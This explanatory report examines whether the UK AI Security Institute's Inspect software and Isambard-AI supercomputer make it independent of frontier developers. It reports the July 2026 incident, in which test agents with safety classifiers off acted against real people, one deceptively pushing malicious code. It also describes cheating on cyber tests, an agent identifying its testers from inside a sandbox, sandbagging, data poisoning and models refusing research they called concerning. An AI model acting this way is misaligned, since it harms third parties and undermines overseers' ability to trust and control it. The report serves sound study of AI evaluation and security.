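# Did in-house evaluation software and public compute make AI testing institutes self-sufficient?

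## What a government needs in order to test an AI model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could cause serious harm. It writes its own tests, has built its own software for running them, Inspect, and has priority use of a national supercomputer, Isambard-AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies (the developers) train frontier models. AISI has none of its own, and no British law obliges a developer to let AISI test one. AISI can therefore supply almost everything a test needs except the model. Good tools might leave an institute needing little from developers beyond access to their models, but that access may be what matters most. Developers may also deal more readily with a capable tester than with a weak one.

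### A research body without legal powers

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and that November turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute a narrow remit. It is "not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations, which are structured and repeatable tests of what a model can do or tends to do, have no pass mark and impose no conditions on a release. Ministers acknowledged in the paper that the work would depend on access to frontier systems. Companies had promised the taskforce priority access earlier that year, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

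The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under that department's *Machinery of Government changes*.

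Neither in-house evaluation software nor public compute gave AISI any power over developers. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on the companies' goodwill. A statute might not guarantee access either. The committee noted that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

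AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. At the end of November, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Developers can therefore still grant or refuse pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release, and some models did not reach AISI in 2024 and again in 2026. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

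Two other public bodies are useful comparisons. One is the US government's testing centre in the Commerce Department (the US centre), which also began as an AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. The other is the European AI Office, which has statutory backing from the EU's AI Act.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Much of the work of testing an AI model, for hacking ability for example, happens before anyone uses the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year or so of testing, covers each stage.

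AISI staff first map how an attacker might use a model to cause harm, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure, and look for an ability involved in the attack that they can measure. Trying out the full attack would be dangerous, so they choose a substitute task. For hacking, this is often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI then writes down the task, the scoring rules, the comparison groups and the format of the results, and reviews and approves them all before it receives the model, a process it calls preregistration. It leaves the final prompts open because it can't tune them without the model.

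Next, AISI needs access to a model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are public. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. To test a closed model, AISI's software sends the task through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to the model. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, then takes place on computers that AISI does not control.

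A language model on its own only produces text, so testers add scaffolding, which consists of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. The model writes a command, and software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching real systems. The software then returns the result. The model reads it and writes another command, and the cycle repeats until the model finds the flag or runs out of budget.

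Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended questions, such as a request to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, take more work. Domain experts write a rubric, a second language model grades the answers against it, and AISI checks that model's grades against those of human experts. Partial credit is also useful because it lets evaluators see how close each model came on tasks that no current model can complete.

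The hardest step is then deciding what the score means. If the model finds six flags out of ten, that result needs a baseline, which may be human experts, novices or earlier models, depending on whose abilities the risk concerns. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out, called elicitation, involves better prompts, better tools, a larger computing budget and sometimes extra training on the subject. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later count, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

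Time limits all of this. AISI's plan has three tiers, with worrying results in one triggering the next:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Manual elicitation and some expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, take another one to two weeks.
- Full red teaming takes several weeks and may include human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search.

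Testing a model that raises concern at every tier could therefore take AISI well over a month, and a developer with a launch date may not allow that much time. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but it considers how similar the proxy must be to the final model an open question.

### Five inputs, and three grades of self-sufficiency

The hacking test used five inputs: software, compute, test content, expertise and the model itself. Software sent the task, ran the loop of commands and recorded the score. Compute ran the sandbox and any grading model, and would also have run the tested model if it were open-weight. The test content was the challenges, rubrics and human baselines. Expertise was needed to choose the route to harm, draw out the model's full abilities and interpret the result. Some of that expertise is secret, which is why the Department for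 Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations.

A government can buy, build or hire the software, compute, test content and expertise it needs, but it cannot get another company's closed model in these ways. Training its own frontier model would not help much, because testers need to find out what the company's model can do. The developer of a closed model also supplies the computing for inference and holds knowledge that testers want. AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best, covering elicitation techniques, planned safeguards and the results of the company's internal tests.

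Self-sufficiency, for a testing institute, is the ability to choose, run and interpret a test without needing the developer's consent or help. It comes in three grades:

1. The institute can build the test: it can design the tasks, write the software and set the baselines.
2. The institute can run the test, with its own staff and tools, once it has a model.
3. The institute can run the test without consent, whatever the developer thinks of the idea.

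An institute may have different grades for different models at the same time. It can reach the third grade with an open-weight model it has downloaded. For an unreleased closed model, it reaches the second grade if the developer agrees and only the first if the developer declines. A closed model already on sale falls between these cases. AISI could sign up like any other customer, but the developer still runs the service, decides which safeguards stay on and can close the account.

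A developer can also consent to testing without helping with it. A law could compel the developer to open an API to testers, but it would be harder to write one that makes its engineers explain, candidly and in time, why the model keeps failing at a particular step.

### What each level of access lets a tester learn

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, sorts testers' access to a model into three levels. At AL1, or black-box access, the tester sends queries and sees outputs. AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). AL3, or white-box access, gives the tester access to everything,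 including the weights and training data. In practice, access arrangements divide more finely than these three levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can show | RUSI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The application that customers use, with its filters on | How the model behaves for ordinary users, and what it refuses | AL1 |
| API | Automated requests, with the tester's own scaffolding | Ability across many repeated tasks, within the safeguards | AL1; AL2 with fine-tuning or word probabilities |
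| Safeguards-off version | A variant with refusals or filters reduced | Underlying ability, and how much the safeguards hold back | No separate level |
| Internal reasoning and logs | The model's full working text, and the developer's records and test results | How a run succeeded or failed, and possible signs of concealment | AL2 for raw reasoning and test results |
| Weights | The model itself | Internal mechanisms, and the effects of retraining | AL3 |

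For a test of dangerous ability, the most important version of a model is the one with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses to attack the target computer scores zero whether or not it has the skill to succeed. The developer has to supply this version, so AISI asks for a "helpful only" model alongside the one the public will get, as well as switches for the safeguards and a fine-tuning API. This arrangement is hard to place in RUSI's scheme because the tester may see only outputs, as at AL1, yet learn something that no amount of querying the public product would reliably reveal.

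The access a tester needs depends on the question. To find out whether safeguards withstand an ordinary attacker, a tester needs the product as sold, because that is what the attacker will have. For other questions, queries alone are not enough. Hurel and colleagues point out that testers can try only a limited number of inputs and bring their own biases to writing them. They also cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that black-box analysis can lead testers to misidentify which part of an input caused an output. Access to the model's raw reasoning helps with some of this, because testers can see where an attempt went wrong. Access to the weights lets testers study the model's internals directly and would also let them run it on their own machines, so it comes closest to removing the developer from the test.

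A model's internals are also what a developer has most reason to guard. The RUSI paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against several security risks. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if its contribution is indirect or limited. Plain querying rates high for jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and medium for theft, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft and for accidental exposure. Being able to alter them is the riskiest kind of access, with high ratings for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access that outlasts its purpose. There is precedent for the worry, since the full weights of Meta's LLaMA model ended up on a public file-sharing network after Meta shared the model with approved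 researchers in February 2023.

The ratings should be treated with some caution because they rest on published research, reported incidents and expert judgement, including that of experts from frontier developers. The paper calls them indicative, and Google supported the project. It covers closed models and private or independent evaluators but excludes government regulators, so applying it to AISI, a state body that does not regulate, goes slightly beyond its scope. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* likewise treats access by governments separately from access by independent evaluators. Still, a stolen copy harms the developer equally whoever lost it, and the matrix gives a fair idea of why a company might offer AISI an API but refuse it the weights.

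Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluation sessions be open to logging and review, and that developers examine patterns in the queries to catch theft. This conflicts with AISI's request for guarantees against logging, which it makes because a developer that keeps the questions could learn the test. AISI tries to reassure companies in other ways. It commissions regular penetration tests of its systems, restricts information to named groups of staff, and assigns code names to companies and individual testing exercises. At the time of the RUSI paper, no shared international standard governed such access, and developers and testers still had to work out its terms case by case.

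## Inspect and the software around it

AISI has more control over its software than over any other input to its tests. It runs many of its evaluations of frontier models on Inspect, its main program. J.J. Allaire, then a staff engineer at the institute, led Inspect's development, and AISI released the code for free on 10 May 2024. The government's press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), called this the first such release by a state-backed body. Inspect carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse it. In *Case study*, Allaire (2024) gave trust as a main reason for this choice, since outside researchers can check the methods themselves.

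### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is a library for the programming language Python. A tester writes a short file describing the test, which AISI calls a task in its manual, *Inspect*. A task has three parts. The dataset holds the questions, usually in a table with the prompt in one column and the right answer, or guidance for grading, in another. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it.

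For a quiz, the solver only has to send each question and collect the reply, but a hacking test requires it to do more. In the manual's capture-the-flag example, the solver is a built-in agent that runs the loop of commands and results. Its tools let the model run commands and Python code inside a container, a common kind of sandbox. The model has three attempts at submitting the flag, and Inspect stops the run after 30 messages to limit the cost if the model is making no progress. Testers can also cap time, cost, or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. All of this takes a couple of dozen lines of code, because Inspect already contains the loop, the tools and the connection to the container.

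For open-ended questions, Inspect can send the model's reply and the reference answer to a language model for grading. By default the model under test grades itself, which is fine for trying out a new task but a poor choice for a safety test. The tester can name a different grader when starting the run. If that grader is also a closed model, its developer controls part of the grading, which a tester can avoid only by using an open-weight grader.

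The same solver works with models from different companies because Inspect has a provider layer, a set of adaptors for more than 20 companies and services that run models. The layer translates each request into the form that a particular API expects. A tester can send the same task to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by changing one name in a command, and can also send it to an open-weight model on their own machine. The questions, tools, limits and marking stay the same, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models than from differences in testing.

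Inspect logs each run, including the messages, tool calls and scores, and comes with a viewer for reading the logs. Evaluators need these transcripts because they can't always tell from a score how a model earned it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a pass rate alone would count a cheat as a success. Long agent runs produce more text than staff can comfortably read, so AISI has released further tools. Inspect Scout automates transcript analysis. Transect, released in October 2026, helps evaluators follow what an agent did, pick out the parts worth investigating, and check their reading against the original text.

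### From 150 answers to one score

Language models do not answer the same way every time, so testers often repeat each question. Suppose a tester puts 50 questions to a model three times each and gets these (invented) results:

| Correct answers out of three | Number of questions | Score for each question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 |

Inspect first combines the repeats for each question and only then combines the questions, an order that AISI sets out in AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. The model's accuracy is therefore:

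(20 × 1 + 12 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 + 12 × 0) / 50 = 30/50 = 60%

The uncertainty comes from how much the scores on the 50 questions vary. Their standard deviation is about 0.404. Dividing that by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of about 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. For a 95% confidence interval, one built-in option in AISI's *Scoring Metrics* multiplies the standard error by the Student's t value, which is about 2.01 for 50 questions. The interval is 60% plus or minus 11.5 points, or roughly 48.5% to 71.5%.

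A tester who treated the 150 answers as independent would get a standard error of 4 points and an interval of about 52% to 68%, which is a third narrower than it should be. Three tries at the same question tend to give similar results (32 of the 50 questions here came out the same way every time), so repeating questions shows much more about the model's consistency on them than about how it would do on new ones. To halve the margin of error, the tester would need about 200 questions. Inspect has a similar correction for groups of related questions, such as several on the same topic.

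Inspect can also combine the repeats without averaging them. It can calculate the chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds, which is 76% here (38 questions out of 50), or the chance that all three do, which is 40%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying until something works, and the second to a business that wants to give the model a routine job. Either of these or the average would be a defensible headline figure, so it helps that AISI fixes its scoring rules before it receives a model.

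AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that if an API request fails or a container crashes while Inspect is scoring, Inspect records an error instead of a wrong answer, and the tester can have it retry. Some scorers label an empty answer as missing, but the default averaging turns that label into a zero. Unless someone checks the log, a model whose answer was blocked by a filter can then look the same as one that doesn't know the answer. The confidence interval doesn't reveal this problem, because it covers random variation in the questions and answers. It would be just as narrow if the testers had done a bad job of elicitation.

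### What evaluators used before, and who uses Inspect now

Before Inspect, organisations that tested models seriously tended to write much of their own software. Some shared tools existed, including Evals, which OpenAI published in 2023, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI. AISI had already begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, three months before it published Inspect. The press release described Inspect as homegrown and did not mention replacing any developer's product. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, credited open-source model projects such as Pythia and OLMo, which publish their evaluation code, as an inspiration. This gives little reason to think that AISI built Inspect to stop relying on a developer's software, but the institute did gain a tool that it could adapt to its own tests and that nobody could take away.

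Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception among other things, offers the best evidence that Inspect is good. After trying Inspect for three months, Apollo retired its own evaluation framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", in particular tools for studying a model's internals and secure sandboxes for agents. It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

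Both accounts come from a June 2026 post in which AISI was promoting its engineering work, so it had reason to choose flattering ones. They are still fairly convincing, because replacing an evaluation framework takes a lot of work and an organisation would not do it as a courtesy. The post's other claims are harder to interpret. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's core code, but many of them may have fixed only one small bug. AISI also wrote that other government institutions had adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but it did not name the institutions or describe what they use the software for.

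A companion library, Inspect Evals, holds ready-to-run tests. AISI created it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and outside contributors write many of the tests. The library had dozens of evaluations when AISI announced it in November 2024 and more than 200 by June 2026, covering coding, reasoning, general knowledge and tasks for agents. A new institute could download it and run tests on its first day. But the tests are mostly public benchmarks, and their questions may be in a model's training data, so a high score could reflect memory. They can't replace private tests of dangerous abilities, which AISI develops separately.

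AISI wanted developers to use Inspect too, and the 2024 press release listed them among the intended users, though that does not prove they adopted it. Petri, an open-source Anthropic tool that uses one model to probe another's behaviour in simulated situations, is better evidence because it runs on Inspect. AISI has used Petri in its own work on alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals people intend for it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly (2026) describes a scaffold that she and four colleagues built on top of Petri. They checked the scaffold's realism by asking the tested models to distinguish its transcripts from records of real use, and none could do so reliably.

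AISI sometimes relies on a developer's tool, such as Anthropic's Petri. This should not worry it much, because it can read and alter Petri's code, and Anthropic cannot recall the copies people already have. The reliance would be more worrying if AISI could only run a test inside software on Anthropic's own computers.

AISI no longer maintains Inspect alone. The manual names Meridian Labs, a company Allaire founded, as joint developer. The main code is still in a British government account on GitHub, while Meridian Labs publishes some add-ons under its own name. The licence allows AISI to carry on with the existing code whatever happens to Meridian Labs, so AISI would not need anyone's permission to keep testing. A public body might well still be nervous about depending on an outside firm for its most important software, since losing the firm's engineers and their knowledge of the code would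 probably slow AISI down.

### The other layers in the Engineering Playbook

Inspect does not provide the computers, the security or the accounts that a large evaluation needs. AISI spent two years building these. On 18 June 2026 it released a guide to them, the Engineering Playbook, with links to the code where it was open. Inspect is one of the Playbook's five layers, called Evaluate. The other four are Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

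Isolate covers the sandboxes for untrusted code. AISI matches the containment to the risk. Inspect works with Docker, which makes lightweight containers that share the core of the host's operating system, and with Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of containers. It also works with systems such as Proxmox that run virtual machines. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer, so it takes more resources than a container but is generally harder to break out of. AISI published its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 to help others set up these sandboxes.

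The institute has also tested its own defences. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break out of containers. In April it reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, all without needing to escape. A sandbox that stops an agent from escaping may still leak information to it, and a model that can work out who is testing it might behave differently during the test.

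Connect routes researchers' requests to outside companies' models through one point, which lets AISI audit the requests and control costs. Without such a layer, researchers might each hold their own keys to a developer's service, and nobody would have a full record of what the organisation had sent or spent. Connect could also let AISI cut staff off from a model quickly, which it had to do weeks after it released the Playbook.

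Run is the platform layer that researchers work on every day. It gives them a machine, data, computing power and a way to turn a prototype into an application that others can use. Every new evaluation team needs something like it, and AISI complained that each team had been building such things from scratch with hardly any documentation.

Scale covers the hosting of the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer, in AISI's case Isambard-AI, which takes the developer out of inference.

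AISI suggests that other organisations could use the Playbook as a reference design for "building their own AISI". That seems plausible for the software. A government that started in 2026 could skip much of the work that AISI did in 2024 and 2025, but it would still have to find the expertise and the models.

### Where the developer takes over

When AISI tests a closed model, its own software, Inspect, sends requests to the developer's API and records the replies. The developer controls what happens in between, including whether to reply at all. Each request needs a key that the developer issues and can revoke. The developer also sets a rate limit, a cap on how much a customer can send in a given time. A rate limit would hardly affect a 150-answer quiz, but a tight one could add days to an evaluation in which hundreds of agents each send long strings of requests.

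The tester also does not control the model's version. The tester requests a model by name, and the developer decides which weights, settings and filters to use under that name. If the company changed one of these during a test, Inspect would keep recording the same name, and AISI would have to notice a change in the answers or rely on the company to mention it. With an open-weight model, the tester has a file that stays the same until someone replaces it.

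Inspect can log a model's reasoning only if the developer returns it, and a developer may return all of it, a summary or nothing. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a post on the programmer's weblog, describes a diagram from one of AISI's technical reports that includes excerpts of a model's reasoning labelled "summarised". The label doesn't show whether AISI or the developer did the summarising. The difference matters to anyone trying to work out what a model intended, since a summary may leave out the sentence they need.

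Even the parts of Inspect that AISI controls need regular work to keep up with the developers. AISI's list of recent changes includes a fix for Google's Gemini models, whose long responses had been cut off by a limit on the output for each request. A tester unaware of this could have mistaken a truncated answer for a poor one. Over 20 providers can change their services at any time, and someone has to adjust Inspect every time they do. The large group of contributors helps, because METR, Apollo and others run into the same faults and also want them fixed.

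Developers also control the filters on their APIs. Some companies let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, which detect and block requests for help with hacking, but only because they treat it as a trusted partner. In July 2026 AISI used that permission in a test that went badly wrong.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It also gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into an open-source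 project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. It would be a mistake to read these figures as rates. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. Some of the tasks also had faulty instructions. Mythos 5 clearly behaved worse here, but these results don't show how often it would do so elsewhere.

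The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when an alarm went off about unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring, and nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation itself while it ran. Staff could reconstruct events afterwards from the transcripts, using automated scans and expert reading, but the transcripts did not help them stop an agent on the first day.

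The agents did not break out of the sandbox, and AISI found no attempt to attack its other systems. The isolation worked as designed, but the design allowed access to the internet. AISI admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its intended scope. This mistake does not fully account for the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not thought this necessary.

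Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, but found it "entirely unsurprising" that, without it and with the classifiers off, the agents attacked real targets. AISI argued that real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate what a model can do, and that such configurations had been common practice among evaluators. It also used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The argument about realism is partly sound, but it does not show that the agents needed unrestricted access, because an agent can download its tools from a list of approved sites. AISI more or less conceded this when it promised to build the same kind of controls into its cyber ranges.

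The failure was largely AISI's own, because it had decided what internet access the models had, written the prompts and chosen how to monitor the runs, though the developers bear some responsibility for how their models behaved. AISI had to notify GitHub and the other affected parties, give a public explanation on 4 August, and stop work that it considered important. An institute that only watched developers run their tests would have avoided all this, but it would have had to believe what they told it. The public might not have been safer either, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* grouped AISI's case with theirs.

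AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed itself to three changes before it would restart them:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and AISI has tightened control over where agents can connect.
- Monitoring now runs alongside an evaluation and can flag or block an action that falls outside its scope.
- AISI has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. Designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

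The second change addresses a criticism from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. He said in an NCSC statement about the recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". The NCSC also supported AISI's repairs. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It described this work as a first phase. AISI says it intends to have METR conduct an independent review, which should be useful, although METR builds on the same software and may share some of AISI's habits.

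The repairs had taken about nine weeks, during which AISI continued some of its testing. On 28 September it published results from a new evaluation that looked for unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But AISI would need less than nine weeks to take a worrying model through every tier of its testing plan, so a developer preparing a release in August could have gone without AISI's most demanding cyber tests.

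AISI ended this interruption by fixing its own systems, but it could not do the same when the US government blocked testers outside the United States from some frontier models that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By the start of December AISI was publishing new cyber results on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber covered in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

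## Isambard-AI and the computing that tests use

Inspect can send a test either to a developer's servers or to computers that AISI controls. A small open-weight model can run on an ordinary machine, but the largest need something closer to a supercomputer. AISI can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, to do research that no developer has to approve. Isambard-AI helps much less with tests of closed models, because AISI doesn't have their weights and so can't run them there.

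### The machine and its other users

Isambard-AI contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, arranged in 1,362 nodes of four. Each superchip joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* puts the machine's speed at over 21 exaflops, or 21 billion billion calculations a second. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) makes clear that this figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for many language models. At the 64-bit precision common in scientific simulation, the machine is roughly a hundred times slower.

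The government confirmed the funding in late 2023, and AI Tech Connect, a website for people who build AI products, gives the cost as £225 million. A first phase with 168 superchips was installed in early 2024. The full machine followed in 2025 and officially opened on 17 July, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025).

Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers for researchers and companies. The pool grew out of a 2023 report, *The Future of Compute*, which found that the UK lacked supercomputers suited to AI. The government responded with a £900 million fund, and in January 2025 it promised to expand the pool at least twentyfold by 2030. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ministers announced the largest addition so far, a £750 million machine due in 2030. A separate £750 million will pay for a general scientific supercomputer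 in Edinburgh, but neither machine will help AISI test the models of the next few years.

Most users have to compete for time on Isambard-AI. In *AIRR compute opportunity*, UKRI, the government's research funding body, invites bids for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months. The largest award would keep about 160 superchips busy for a year, or 3% of the machine. UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also reserved the right to pause projects for high-priority work and "urgent national requirements". That would be one way to make room for AISI quickly if ministers considered a test urgent.

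AISI's share of Isambard-AI is harder to establish. Alam and colleagues wrote that the machine "must support" the institute's mission alongside open academic research, but did not say for how many hours. The University of Bristol and UKRI give no figure for AISI in their descriptions of the machine either. AI Tech Connect claims that AISI has a ring-fenced share, but gives neither its size nor a source. The best account of AISI's use comes from Jason Gwartz of AISI, whose talk is listed in the draft programme for the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026*. He wrote that AISI had used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots, for everything from daily coding to large training jobs. This shows that AISI uses the machine regularly, but not how large its share is.

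### Research that needs no developer

AISI uses some of this computing for experiments on how models come to behave as they do. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes one that AISI ran with Geodesic Research to test whether training a model on many stories about deceptive or dangerous AI makes it more likely to act that way. The researchers trained language models from scratch, adding made-up news, research articles and fiction about AI to the training data. The experiment requires control over all the training data, so it would be impossible with a finished commercial model, even one released with its weights, because the company has already chosen that data.

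AISI has also used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Hazell describes the study as a joint project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. AISI presumably did not need Anthropic's computers, though Anthropic's knowledge of how companies train models would have been useful.

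Research of this kind can still leave an institute dependent on developers. At the Isambard summit, AISI's Sid Black was due to present a study of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team tried to hide sandbagging and another tried to detect it with ten methods, none of which was reliable enough to be conclusive. According to Black's summary, the more effective methods need deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. AISI can develop such methods on models it has trained itself, but it can't use them on a closed model unless the developer gives it access to the internals.

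### How many chips a trillion-parameter model needs

The other job that Isambard-AI can do without a developer is hosting open-weight models. The main constraint is memory, since the chips have to hold all of a model's parameters (its weights) while it runs. The memory for the weights is:

number of parameters × bytes per parameter

An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its weights. According to the University of Bristol, a node of Isambard-AI has about 864 GB of memory, or 216 GB for each of its four superchips. The model therefore needs at least five superchips, which is more than one node has. Two nodes would hold the weights and leave about 728 GB free.

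The answer changes with the precision of the stored numbers:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fewest superchips | Fewest nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 3 | 1 |

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits lets it run on fewer chips, but the rounding can make the model slightly worse. A tester who does this when an attacker would not may therefore underestimate what the attacker could do with the model.

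These figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which grows with the length of the text and the number of test runs in progress. The 728 GB left over on two nodes would go towards this. The 216 GB includes memory attached to the general-purpose processor, which the GPU can use, but more slowly than its own. If only half the memory were fast, for example, and AISI wanted all the weights in the fast half, the model would need ten superchips instead of five. Training takes several times more memory, because the computer has to track how it is adjusting each parameter.

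Even so, AISI can easily host the model. Running eight superchips continuously for a year uses about 70,000 GPU hours, which is near the bottom of the range that UKRI offers to ordinary applicants. Running a large batch of tests quickly would take many copies of the model, but Isambard-AI as a whole has room for 681. The software is not a great obstacle either. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Distributed vLLM Inference* is a tutorial on spreading a language model over several nodes, and AISI's Engineering Playbook covers the same task. By mid-2026 the centre was also preparing an inference service that would let people use models on Isambard-AI without setting them up themselves, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*.

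By the same arithmetic, Isambard-AI could very likely run a closed model if the developer handed over the weights, so a lack of chips is not the obstacle.

### Did Isambard-AI free AISI from developers' servers?

The website AI Tech Connect makes the strongest case that public compute made testing institutes self-sufficient. It describes Isambard-AI as AISI's main machine for evaluations, and claims that when AISI runs one, "it is not buying time from the company whose model is on trial". Its evidence is the alignment study by Souly and her colleagues, which it presents as the first published case study from AISI's work on the supercomputer. That study used a scaffold built on Anthropic's tool Petri.

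Souly and her colleagues put four closed models to work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. One was OpenAI's GPT-5. The other three were Anthropic's Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 that the company had not yet released. The researchers found no sabotage, although Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with research that they described as concerning. The paper does not mention Isambard-AI.

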